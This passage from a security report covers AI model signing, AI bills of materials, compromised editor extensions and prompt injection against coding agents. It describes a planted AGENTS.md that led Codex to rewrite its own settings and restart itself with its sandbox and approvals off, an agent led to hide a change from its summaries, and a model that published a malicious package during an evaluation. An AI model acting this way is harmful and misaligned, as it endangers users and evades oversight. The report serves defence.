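In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The checkpoint quarantines the model and records what is missing. The publisher or the team can then supply a signature or convert the files. If the model tries to contact a server during a test load, the checkpoint can block it. Tan and colleagues haven't yet reported any tests of the design, and they say it can't fully detect subtle backdoors in the weights. Quarantine is still a sensible default because so few models come with good evidence of their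 origin and contents.

The current OMS format allows only one kind of claim in each file. Maruseac told OpenSSF that a model with a long history could have a few files of weights and tens of files of signatures. The working group wants version 2 to put all the claims in one file. One proposal was to give each claim its own line, but then an attacker could delete a line without invalidating the remaining signatures. The group also plans to extend signing to datasets and to files of instructions for agents, such as AGENTS.md. The existing library could sign these with little change.

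A more basic limitation of attestations is that a signed statement can still be false, such as a laboratory's account of its training data. Gan and Ghodsi describe Atlas, a research system that runs its recording software in a protected part of the processor to make the record harder to falsify. For most models, users still have to trust the publisher's account.

### How many models are signed

Some model catalogues now sign models routinely. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog, and according to CoSAI it has done so for models published there since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's data science site, has worked with the group on a system that automatically signs models when their authors upload them. OpenSSF calls the system a prototype.

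Automatic signing is easy for authors, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. But the signature doesn't show what happened to the model before the upload. If an attacker takes over an author's account, the system may sign the attacker's model too.

Recent figures on signing at Hugging Face are hard to find. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reported that 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%, had signed commits. A commit is a saved set of changes to a repository, and signing one shows who made the changes. This differs from signing a complete model with OMS, which didn't exist yet. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) adds that Hugging Face didn't make users' public keys available, so the researchers had to use the site's own label to tell whether a signature was valid.

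These figures are too old to show how common signing is today, but they suggest that authors rarely sign when it takes extra effort and few users ask for it. An employer that banned all models without a publisher's signature might ban most of the models its developers use.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in a code library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which programs contain it. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) also lists models, datasets and related information.

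The two main formats for recording a model's origin and contents are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX describes a model as a component with a name, version, supplier, licence and hashes. It also has a "model card" section for details such as training data, architecture, test results and limitations. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0. Its AI fields include the model's type, training, limitations, safety risk, energy use and degree of autonomy.

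Either format leaves many fields optional, so governments have tried to agree on a minimum. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 elements in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author of the list, date, author's signature |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, outside services |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, origin, licence |
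| Datasets | 10 | Source, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls in use, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, uptime |

The list is voluntary. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the list will probably change as AI develops. Its elements add to those of an ordinary SBOM. The US agency CISA and its partners issued new guidance on ordinary SBOMs in July, titled *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Australia's cybersecurity centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes in its version that the ordinary elements apply to all software and that AI systems may need more.

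The most useful element for a managed laptop is the model's hash, because a company can use it to match an entry on the list to a file on the disk. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says this may be the hash "of the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a publisher could meet the guidance by hashing only the weights. The list would then not help a company detect a changed template.

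The group considered adding an element for how much a system can decide by itself, which it thought might become more relevant with agents. It left this out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The omission is unfortunate for employers, because an agent that can run commands can do much more damage than a model that only summarises text, even if both contain the same weights.

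The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also says that an AI BOM isn't sufficient by itself, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

### How complete the lists are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest study of AI BOMs so far, measured how much of the necessary information publishers make available. It covered 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers, not the publishers, generated a CycloneDX list for each model, using a tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

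The tool scores each list out of 100 for completeness. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Some fields were much more common than others:

| Information | Share of lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
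| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average score overstates the quality of the lists. The tool creates the basic structure of each CycloneDX file itself and gives 20 points for it, so every model gets those points. The model card section is worth 30 points, and the average model earned about six. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

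Some of the zeros probably understate what publishers documented. It is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 publishers described what their model was for, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limitations in the tool's extraction may have affected the results. Several of the empty fields, such as those for autonomy and standards compliance, use SPDX names, and the tool may not be able to fill them in from a Hugging Face page.

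Models that linked to a research paper and named their datasets were better documented in other ways. About 49% of them listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither. The difference may simply reflect how thorough their publishers were in general.

A high score isn't a sign that a model is trustworthy. Many of the 269 models with the top score were copies of well-known models, such as Llama and Qwen, in the GGUF format. Someone other than the original developer may have converted them, and the score doesn't show whether that person changed anything else. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report don't include a hash of the weights, so a list could score well and still be hard to match to a file.

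### Checking signatures and lists on a managed laptop

Signatures and lists help only if some program checks them, and the obvious candidates are the programs that load models. In July 2026, Maruseac told OpenSSF that frameworks such as PyTorch might in future refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. Maruseac also named Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, among the tools to which volunteers could add signing. Such a program can download a model in the background the first time a script needs it, so the developer may never see a page that says who published it. It may check that the download arrived intact, but that doesn't establish who made the model.

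No common device management product is well known for checking OMS signatures or reading AI BOMs, so an employer should ask its vendor about both. A product that supports ordinary code signing may do neither, because operating systems check signatures on programs but treat models as data files.

An employer can check models without waiting for these products to change. OpenSSF's signing tool has a command for checking a model, and many device management systems can run a script that uses it on every laptop. The employer would need to specify in the script whose signatures to accept and where the models are. Finding the models is a problem in itself (discussed below).

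The second problem is easier if the company uses an internal mirror. When someone asks for a new model, the security team checks the publisher's signature if there is one, scans the files, and tests the model if necessary. It then signs the whole folder with the company's own identity. Laptops need to accept only one signer, and the method also works for the many models whose publishers never signed them. For those models, the company's signature shows only that the security team approved this exact copy, not where the model came from.

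The team can create an AI BOM at the same time. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group explicitly allows someone other than the producer to write one, and asks whoever writes it to mark missing information, such as a version number, as unknown. The company would have the files, so it could at least record each one's hash and where it was downloaded from. If researchers later found that a model was malicious, the company could search its laptops for files with those hashes, even if a developer had renamed them.

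## Packages, editor extensions and agent plug-ins

An employer can approve one copy of a model and use it for months. Extensions, plug-ins and packages change far more often, so approving one usually means trusting its future versions too, along with every company that handles them before they reach the laptop.

### How an update reaches a laptop

To publish an editor extension, a developer opens an account with a marketplace and uploads the files under an ID such as anthropic.claude-code, which combines the publisher's name with the extension's. The marketplace runs some automatic checks and lists the new version. The editor regularly checks for new versions and, if automatic updates are on, installs them in the user's own folder without prompting the user.

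Microsoft runs the Visual Studio Marketplace for its editor, VS Code. Cursor, like many other editors based on VS Code, gets its extensions from Open VSX, a separate open registry. Cursor caches copies on its own systems, and its users download from there. An attacker could therefore tamper with a Claude Code update at Anthropic, at Open VSX or at Cursor, and the developer would see only a new version number.

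Hall (2026) explains in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an editor extension runs with the permissions of the editor and the person using it. It can read the developer's source code and local files as soon as the editor loads it. Phone operating systems are stricter and generally prevent each app from accessing other apps' data.

Agent plug-ins have similar access. A plug-in is a bundle that can include skills, commands, scripts and settings for MCP servers. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, which develops Cursor, published a shared plug-in format called Agent Plugins 1.0 in August 2026. A shared format makes it easier to offer one plug-in, useful or malicious, to users of several agents.

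Red Hat (2026) warned the same month that Claude Code plug-ins run without a sandbox, a restricted environment that would limit what they can reach. It also found that reinstalling a plug-in fetches the current contents of its code repository's default branch (the main line of development). The user approves only the installation. After that, a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, all without separate approval for each step.

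Packages usually reach a device when a developer or an agent runs an installation command. Some package managers let a package run a script during installation, so malicious code can run before any program uses the package. An agent may also recommend a malicious package. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September. An attacker took over an active coding assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned PyPI package. The malware stole GitHub tokens, and the attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 internal repositories.

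### The tampered Claude Code extension

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the October 2026 attack on its marketplace began with Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it, and an attacker used the key to copy records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025.

A few of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. On 29 October, the attacker used one of those to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly in the marketplace's cache.

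The copies were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor says at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions from the cache that day, and the malware may have run on fewer laptops than that. Open VSX never had the tampered files. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that Microsoft said its own marketplace and the npm version were also unaffected.

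The attacker had added code to the start of the extension's main file. It ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, even if the developer never opened Claude Code. The code was meant to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, a standard method of logging in to a computer remotely. It tried to do five things:

1. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the user's account.
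2. It tried to turn on the laptop's SSH service.
3. It opened a connection from the laptop to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could send traffic back. This is called a reverse tunnel, and it can get around a firewall that blocks only incoming connections.
4. It installed scripts to restart the tunnel after a reboot and retry it about once a minute.
5. It sent the attacker details of the laptop, including the username, working folders and names of environment variables (settings that often hold passwords or keys), but not their values.

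The second step usually failed because turning on SSH requires administrator rights. The extension didn't have those rights on most Windows and macOS laptops, and the malware included no exploit for gaining them.

The attacker had also made mistakes. On a Mac, the malware checked whether remote login (SSH) was off by looking for the word "Off" in macOS's reply. When the malware ran without administrator rights, macOS returned an error message without that word, so the malware never tried to turn SSH on. On Windows, it sent its command to a Unix shell that Windows doesn't normally have. Fixing these errors would not have helped the attacker much on most managed laptops, because the extension would still have lacked the necessary rights.

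Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in through the tunnel on laptops where this step failed. But Hall points out that if a developer had already turned on remote login, the new key and the tunnel could have been enough to log in. Some developers do use it, so an employer could not assume that every laptop without administrator rights was safe.

Even where the login failed, the malware had added the key, installed its scripts and sent out the laptop's details. Uninstalling the extension didn't remove the scripts. Cursor's *Security notice* told affected users to remove the key, scripts and tunnel, and to replace any credentials accessible from the laptop.

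### Which controls would have worked

The results below assume a company that allowed Claude Code in Cursor and had automatic updates on, except where the control changes this.

| Control | Effect on the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | None | The tampered copies used Anthropic's real extension ID |
| Package signature | Could have stopped it | The editor would have had to require a signature that the attacker couldn't make |
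| Allowlist by publisher | None | The company would already have approved Anthropic |
| Allowlist by version | Would have stopped updates to unapproved versions | The attacker tampered only with 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Updates delayed by a day | Would probably have stopped it | Cursor removed the copies after about 11 hours |
| Least privilege | Limited it | The malware usually couldn't turn on SSH |
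| EDR | Could have limited it | The malware changed files and opened connections that EDR can record |

A verified publisher badge shows that a marketplace has checked who owns an account. That check didn't help here because the attacker didn't need Anthropic's account. If Anthropic or Open VSX had signed the extension before it reached Cursor's cache, the editor could have detected the change by checking the signature. A signature made by the cache itself would have given less protection, because an attacker who controlled the cache might also have been able to sign files. NIST's control CM-14 provides for signature checks.

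Version rules can also allow a tampered file if it has an approved version number. If the company had approved version 2.1.312 before the attack, a new employee who installed it on 29 October could have received the tampered copy. The company could have avoided this by approving the file's hash as well as its version.

Blocking the hashes of known malicious files would have been less reliable. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313 and the hashes of two extension packages. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the notice as updated on 30 October, covers both versions and lists four package hashes. Only one of these was in the first notice, with the wrong version number, so a company that relied on the original list would have missed the other three packages. An allowlist of approved hashes would have blocked all four without anyone having to identify them first.

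The benefit of a delay depends on when it starts. If the editor counts from the date a version was first published, an attacker can replace an old version's file without triggering a new delay. A company with its own mirror can count from when it received each file. The company also needs to act on warnings during the delay, or it will hold a malicious file for a day and then release it to everyone.

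EDR gave some protection in practice. Phorion, which employs Hall and sells EDR for Macs, detected the tampered extension. An editor that adds an SSH key, creates a startup item and opens a tunnel to an unfamiliar server is unusual, and each action leaves a record. But developers also use SSH legitimately, and other EDR products might not have raised an alert. EDR would also have acted only after the malware started.

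### Nx Console and the breach at GitHub

In May 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension for a tool that builds large software projects. Nx Console wasn't an AI product, but it was distributed through the same marketplaces as AI extensions and had the same access to developers' laptops. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) gives the Nx Console developers' account of the attack.

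The attack began on 11 May, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. They had compromised TanStack's publishing process, so the packages had valid provenance records. An Nx contributor installed one of the malicious versions 77 minutes after its release. The malware ran during installation and stole the contributor's GitHub access token.

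The project the contributor was working on had a setting to prevent this. It was meant to make pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, refuse any package version less than seven days old. But the project specified pnpm 10.14, which ignored the setting without giving a warning because pnpm supports it only from version 10.16.

A week later, on 18 May, an attacker used the contributor's identity to release Nx Console 18.95.0. At the time, any core contributor could publish a version without a second person's approval. The malicious version was on Microsoft's marketplace from 12:30 to 12:48 UTC and on Open VSX from 12:33 to 13:09.

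Other accounts of these times differ. The 11-minute figure for Microsoft's marketplace, which also appears in Hsu's summary, starts from the email that alerted a maintainer, about six minutes after the extension went online. StepSecurity, a company that analysed the attack, said Open VSX was unaffected, but Open VSX's own figures show 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx's data showed that editors started the extension about 6,000 times. The same laptop can start it several times, so fewer than 6,000 people may have been affected. Nx suspects that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates, which were the main way the malware spread. An employer would have needed its own record of extension versions to know which laptops to check.

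This malware was more dangerous than the code in the Claude Code extension because it searched for GitHub and cloud service tokens, SSH keys and files of passwords. StepSecurity found that it also looked for Claude Code's settings file. A normal user account can usually read all of these, so removing administrator rights would have done little to prevent the theft.

One victim worked at GitHub. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) reports that on 18 May the company detected and contained a compromise of an employee's device involving a malicious VS Code extension. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, and GitHub said this roughly matched its findings so far.

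GitHub said it had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside those repositories, although some of the repositories contained excerpts from customer support conversations. GitHub didn't name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identified it as Nx Console.

The extension was online for little more than half an hour, but it led GitHub to replace its most important credentials within about a day. GitHub also replaced the key it uses to sign updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of its software that customers run themselves. Those customers had to install the new public key before they could receive further updates, even if they had never used the extension.

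Nx has since required a second person to approve each release of the extension. An employer can ask a publisher for this control but can't impose it. The employer's options were more limited than in the Cursor attack. A publisher check or a signature wouldn't have helped, because the malicious version came through the real publisher's release process. Allowing only approved versions would have stopped it, as would waiting an hour before installing new versions.

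On 27 May, the malicious release received an entry in CVE, the public list of known software flaws, and CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Corgea (2026) gives 10 June as the deadline for the federal systems that the catalogue covers. The listing helps companies whose vulnerability scanners check editor extensions. But an automatic update would have replaced version 18.95.0 with a clean one and left the malware's other files in place, so a scanner that checked only the installed version could have missed the infection.

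### Plugin4Shell and unverified pins

Some marketplaces for agent plug-ins control updates by pinning. A reviewer approves one commit (a saved snapshot of the plug-in's code), and the marketplace records its 40-character hash. The agent should then install exactly that code, even if the publisher later changes the repository.

On 17 September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR disclosed that four popular coding agents didn't check whether they had received the approved code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* covers Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. In most of them, the flaw came from the way Git, the system that stores the code and its history, handles names. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the attack:

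1. An attacker gains control of a plug-in's repository after a reviewer has approved a commit.
2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is the same 40 characters as the approved commit's hash. The branch contains malicious code, and the attacker makes it the default.
3. The agent asks Git for the approved hash. Git finds a branch and a commit that match, and chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the approved commit.

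Gemini CLI had a different version of the problem. It fetched the correct commit, but Git uses the name FETCH_HEAD for what it has just fetched, so if the default branch was also named FETCH_HEAD, the next step could use that branch instead of the commit.

AIR calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, according to Trent, so a harmless plug-in could suddenly become malicious. The attacker still has to control the repository of a plug-in the victim has installed. This isn't very difficult, since the attacker may have published the plug-in or taken over an abandoned repository. AIR had earlier reported that 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

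The fix takes one line of code. After fetching the plug-in, the agent checks which commit it has and stops if the hash differs from the approved one. Anthropic added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI added it in Codex 0.146.0. By 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR says a marketplace can't fully solve the problem. A marketplace could accept only plug-ins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes, but this wouldn't protect Gemini CLI users. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plug-ins, and says its customers were not affected, but its technical argument is sound because only the agent can check which code has reached the laptop.

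In both Plugin4Shell and the Nx attack, the software failed to enforce a rule and gave the user no sign of this. An assessor checking the marketplace's records would have found a correct hash for every plug-in, and one checking the project's pnpm settings would have found a seven-day delay.

These controls therefore need a practical test. A security team can try to install a package published that morning to confirm that the package manager blocks it, and can compare an installed plug-in with the approved commit. Hsu recommends an automatic check that stops the build if pnpm is too old to support the delay. This is better than a single test because someone may later change the pnpm version.

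### How long to delay updates

The recent cases support delaying new releases by at least a day. Cursor removed the tampered Claude Code extension after about 11 hours, and both marketplaces removed the malicious Nx Console release within 40 minutes. A public warning about the TanStack packages appeared less than five hours after their release.

Trent also cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a security evaluation. The model treated the evaluation as a simulation, but its isolation from the internet had failed. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package before PyPI removed it, about an hour after publication.

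All these cases became public because someone found the malware, so they are weak evidence about attacks that stay hidden longer. The key-stealing skill on VirusTotal, for example, went undetected for nearly two months. An attacker who knows that companies wait a week could also write malware that does nothing for ten days.

A delay gives maintainers and security companies time to discover a problem and act, even if most employers adopt the same policy and few people install the update early. In the Nx case, a maintainer noticed an unexpected email about the release. Security companies also scan new packages without using them for work.

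Delaying updates also delays genuine security fixes. A company that waited a week for every update would have left its developers exposed to Plugin4Shell for a week after the fix was available. NIST's control on fixing flaws, SI-2, lets each organisation set its own deadline for installing security updates, so it permits a short delay. A sensible policy might hold ordinary updates for a few days and let the security team release an urgent fix sooner, once someone has confirmed with the publisher that it is genuine.

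### What registries check before publication

Open VSX now scans new versions of extensions before publishing them. This should be safer than removing malware after publication, because automatic updates can spread an extension within minutes. But Open VSX approved the malicious version of Nx Console after a scan of about three minutes. Microsoft's marketplace also accepted it after checking its signature and manifest (the file that describes the extension) and running a basic malware scan.

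In May, Microsoft's marketplace emailed publishers whenever someone uploaded a new version, but Open VSX did not. The email seems to have made more difference than either scan. The Nx maintainer removed the extension from Microsoft's marketplace 11 minutes after receiving it, and only then thought to check Open VSX, where the extension stayed online for another 21 minutes. Such notifications are easy to send and reach the person most likely to know that a release is not genuine. They would be less useful if the attacker had also taken over the publisher's email account.

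*Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX had been contacting the same domain. Nineteen of them collected information that identified private code repositories and the automated systems that build software from them. Checking the publisher would be more useful against these extensions than it was in the Cursor or Nx attacks, because the counterfeiters imitated publishers whose accounts they didn't control.

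Open VSX keeps a list of malicious extension IDs and blocks their use. Later in August, it removed three IDs from the list so that the real publishers could claim them (Gooding, 2026, *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign*). This prevents another impostor from taking the IDs, but the same ID in an employer's records may then refer to malware in July and a genuine product in September. An inventory therefore also needs the version, the installation date and preferably the file's hash.

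None of Open VSX's checks could have stopped the attack on Cursor, because the attacker put the files on the cache without sending them through the registry. Cursor responded by checking that every other extension in its marketplace was authentic and rebuilding the store. Where its suppliers' systems allowed, it also restricted the network locations from which their credentials work. This restriction addresses the start of the attack, since a key that worked only from Fireworks' own network would have been of little use to whoever found it.

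## Instruction files and MCP servers

In the Cursor and Nx Console attacks, the attackers had to get malicious code onto the laptop. If the laptop has a coding agent, a text file may be enough, because the agent can fetch the code itself.

Suppose the developer opens her project and asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent's software looks for an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, and sends its contents to the model with her request and short descriptions of the available skills and tools. The model replies with an action, such as running a command, and the agent carries it out with her permissions. If AGENTS.md includes a line about installing a certain package before running the tests, the agent will often install it, even though she never asked for the package and the file contains no program.

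VS Code adds AGENTS.md to every chat request by default and treats it as instructions, according to Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking*. The shared AGENTS.md specification has no security model and doesn't distinguish documentation from authoritative instructions.

The folder where an agent starts determines which instruction files it reads. If Codex can't find a project's main folder, it checks the current one, according to OpenAI documentation cited in David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026). Claude Code has its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that Claude Code looks in the starting folder and every folder above it, and uses any AGENTS.md that has no CLAUDE.md beside it. A file outside a project can therefore affect work inside it.

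### Persuading a model or configuring a program

An instruction file or a skill has an effect only if the model follows it. The model may follow an instruction in one session and refuse it in the next, and a small change in wording can affect which it does.

Configuration files, by contrast, can cause commands to run without involving the model. Many coding tools let a project include settings that name a command to run, for example whenever someone opens the folder or starts an agent session. An ordinary program reads the setting and runs the command, so the model cannot refuse it.

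Configuration files are easier to defend against than instruction files because they have a fixed format. A security team can find out which fields run commands and search for them, but it can't list every sentence that might manipulate a model. However, attackers can combine the two kinds of file by using text to get an agent to change its own configuration, after which the attack no longer depends on the model following that text.

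### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer as it was about to install function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it had come from an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet report in Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October) that nobody knew how the file had got there.

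*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes a file of about 13 kilobytes that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end. The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped, because the agent refuses a short request to install the package.

Weizman and Samet then tested the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

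Codex first added an MCP server to its own settings, with a start command that installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the command, whichever project the user opened. Deleting AGENTS.md would not remove the new entry.

Codex's sandbox blocked the download at first, but Codex was able to get around this by starting a second session with its sandbox and approval prompts turned off. David writes that the file told Codex to do this, while KIberblick quotes Forever Security describing the option Codex used as one "the model wrote itself". These accounts could both be true if the file asked for an unrestricted session without giving the exact command.

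The researchers tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file that they wrote themselves and had not found on any customer's computer. The file presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. In about half of the tests, Claude Code made the change and then sent its requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server. They used the token successfully with Anthropic's real service. In about a fifth of the tests, they also got Claude Code to run their code within the same session.

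The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two products, because the two files had different aims and Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change.

It is also unclear how the attacker delivered the file. Weizman and Samet showed that a web page can save an AGENTS.md in Downloads without a click, but they don't know whether the customer's file arrived that way. David reports that when BleepingComputer tried the demonstration, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, and Brave asked for approval first.

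Forever Security's figures on how many people are exposed also need care. It reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but in the same post it writes that half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants at all. The customers are companies, so one employee may be enough for a company to be counted. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives a more concrete figure of more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that customers had started from that folder. People do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded, so the habit is plausible even if the percentage is imprecise.

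### Is there anything for vendors to patch?

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is doing what its makers intended. They compare the agent to a browser that correctly displays a phishing page. In their view, the danger comes from a folder that websites can write to and that agents trust as if the user had filled it.

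Neither company had responded publicly by 2 November, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). VPNLab.io notes that both already advise users to start agents in the project's folder.

OpenAI did reply to an earlier NVIDIA report about a related attack. In NVIDIA's test, a compromised code library detected that it was running under Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised library, according to daily.dev's *Mitigating indirect AGENTS.md injection attacks in agentic environments*.

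OpenAI has a point, since a malicious library can already run code with the user's permissions. But that argument doesn't cover the Downloads case, in which no malicious code was running before the agent read the file. Even in NVIDIA's case, the instruction file could stay in the project after someone removed the library, and the developer would be relying on a summary that the attacker influenced.

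The claim that there is "nothing to patch" also goes too far. In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed two configuration-injection attacks on Claude Code that share a CVE entry. *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026) describes another entry, for an attack that steals an API key by redirecting Claude Code's traffic. Weizman and Samet's attack on Claude Code had a similar result but worked by persuading the model.

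Vendors could also make design changes that employers can't easily add to someone else's product. Windows and macOS can mark files that came from the internet, and an agent could check for that mark before following an instruction file. Vendors could refuse to trust Downloads as a project folder, or prevent an agent from changing its own settings without a person's approval. These changes would make this attack harder, although the model could still be manipulated.

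### The Miasma worm

The Miasma worm spread through code repositories in mid-2026. It used the settings of seven common tools to start its code, so it didn't depend on a model following malicious instructions. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (June 2026) examines one commit to a public project in detail.

The commit looked like a routine dependency update from GitHub's own automation, but it was unsigned. It added six files, five of which served only to start the sixth, a 4.3-megabyte script containing an encrypted program. The program stole credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories that the attacker had created.

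The five starting files and two others from the same campaign were aimed at these tools:

- Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which are or include coding agents
- VS Code, the editor
- npm, Composer and Bundler, which install packages for JavaScript, PHP and Ruby

Some of these tools run the command when a developer installs dependencies or runs tests. Others run it when she opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after prompting her once to trust the folder. A developer who has just copied a repository to read it will probably agree, and may not realise that this also allows a command to run.

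The attacker tried to avoid detection. The large script was too big for GitHub's code search to index, so only the small starting files would show up in a search. The commit's title included a tag for skipping automated build checks. The script's encryption changed between versions, so blocking the hash of one version would not have stopped the next.

SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories but didn't count infected laptops, and a repository could have affected many developers or none. SafeDep sells tools for finding malicious packages, but anyone can inspect the commit, so its account is easier to check than Forever Security's.

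Attackers can use Git in the same way. Its settings can name a program to run, and some coding agents call Git in the background to learn about a project. Cloning a repository doesn't copy the sender's Git settings, but a zip file or shared drive can include them. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold Security, which studied the problem, advises users to inspect those settings before starting an agent and vendors to override the dangerous ones whenever their agents call Git.

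### Instructions from outside the project

An agent may also follow instructions in bug reports, web pages and the setup guides that come with code, even though the people who wrote them have no authority over the project.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested this with issues, the reports users file to ask for a fix. The researchers, at Concordia University, produced 696 malicious variants of six issues from two real Python projects. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time, but they all derive from the same six issues, so far fewer than 696 of them are independent.

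Similarly, hidden instructions in README setup guides led agents to send sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026). The attackers' success rate was lower under other conditions.

Some harmful instructions are just mistakes. Websites increasingly publish llms.txt files to help language models use their content. Israeli researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to large technology companies, defence contractors and Fortune 500 companies, and found 8,265 of these files. On 120 sites, about one in 50, a file pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered. An attacker could have registered the name, and agents following the file would then have reached the attacker's package or site.

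The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless test packages under them. A machine that ran one of the packages contacted their server within an hour, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). In this case, a company could have checked that the publisher was genuine and still received a dangerous instruction.

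Tenet, a security company, planted instructions in fake error reports. It found 2,388 organisations with exposed reporting keys for Sentry, a service many companies use to collect error reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a report with a false "Resolution" section that led an agent to download and run Tenet's test package. Hackread reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code. The 2,388 organisations were exposed to the technique, but many may not have had an agent that read the reports.

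### How an MCP server is installed and trusted

To add an MCP server, the developer or her agent usually adds an entry to the agent's settings. For a remote server, the entry gives a web address. For a local one, it gives a command, and the process then goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs the command when a session starts. Many setup guides use a command that downloads the server's package and starts it in one step, so the developer may get a newer version each time.
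2. The server starts as an ordinary program under the developer's account.
3. It sends the agent a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each.
4. The agent passes this list to the model, which uses it to decide when to call a tool.
5. When the model calls a tool, the server does the work and returns a result, which the model also reads.

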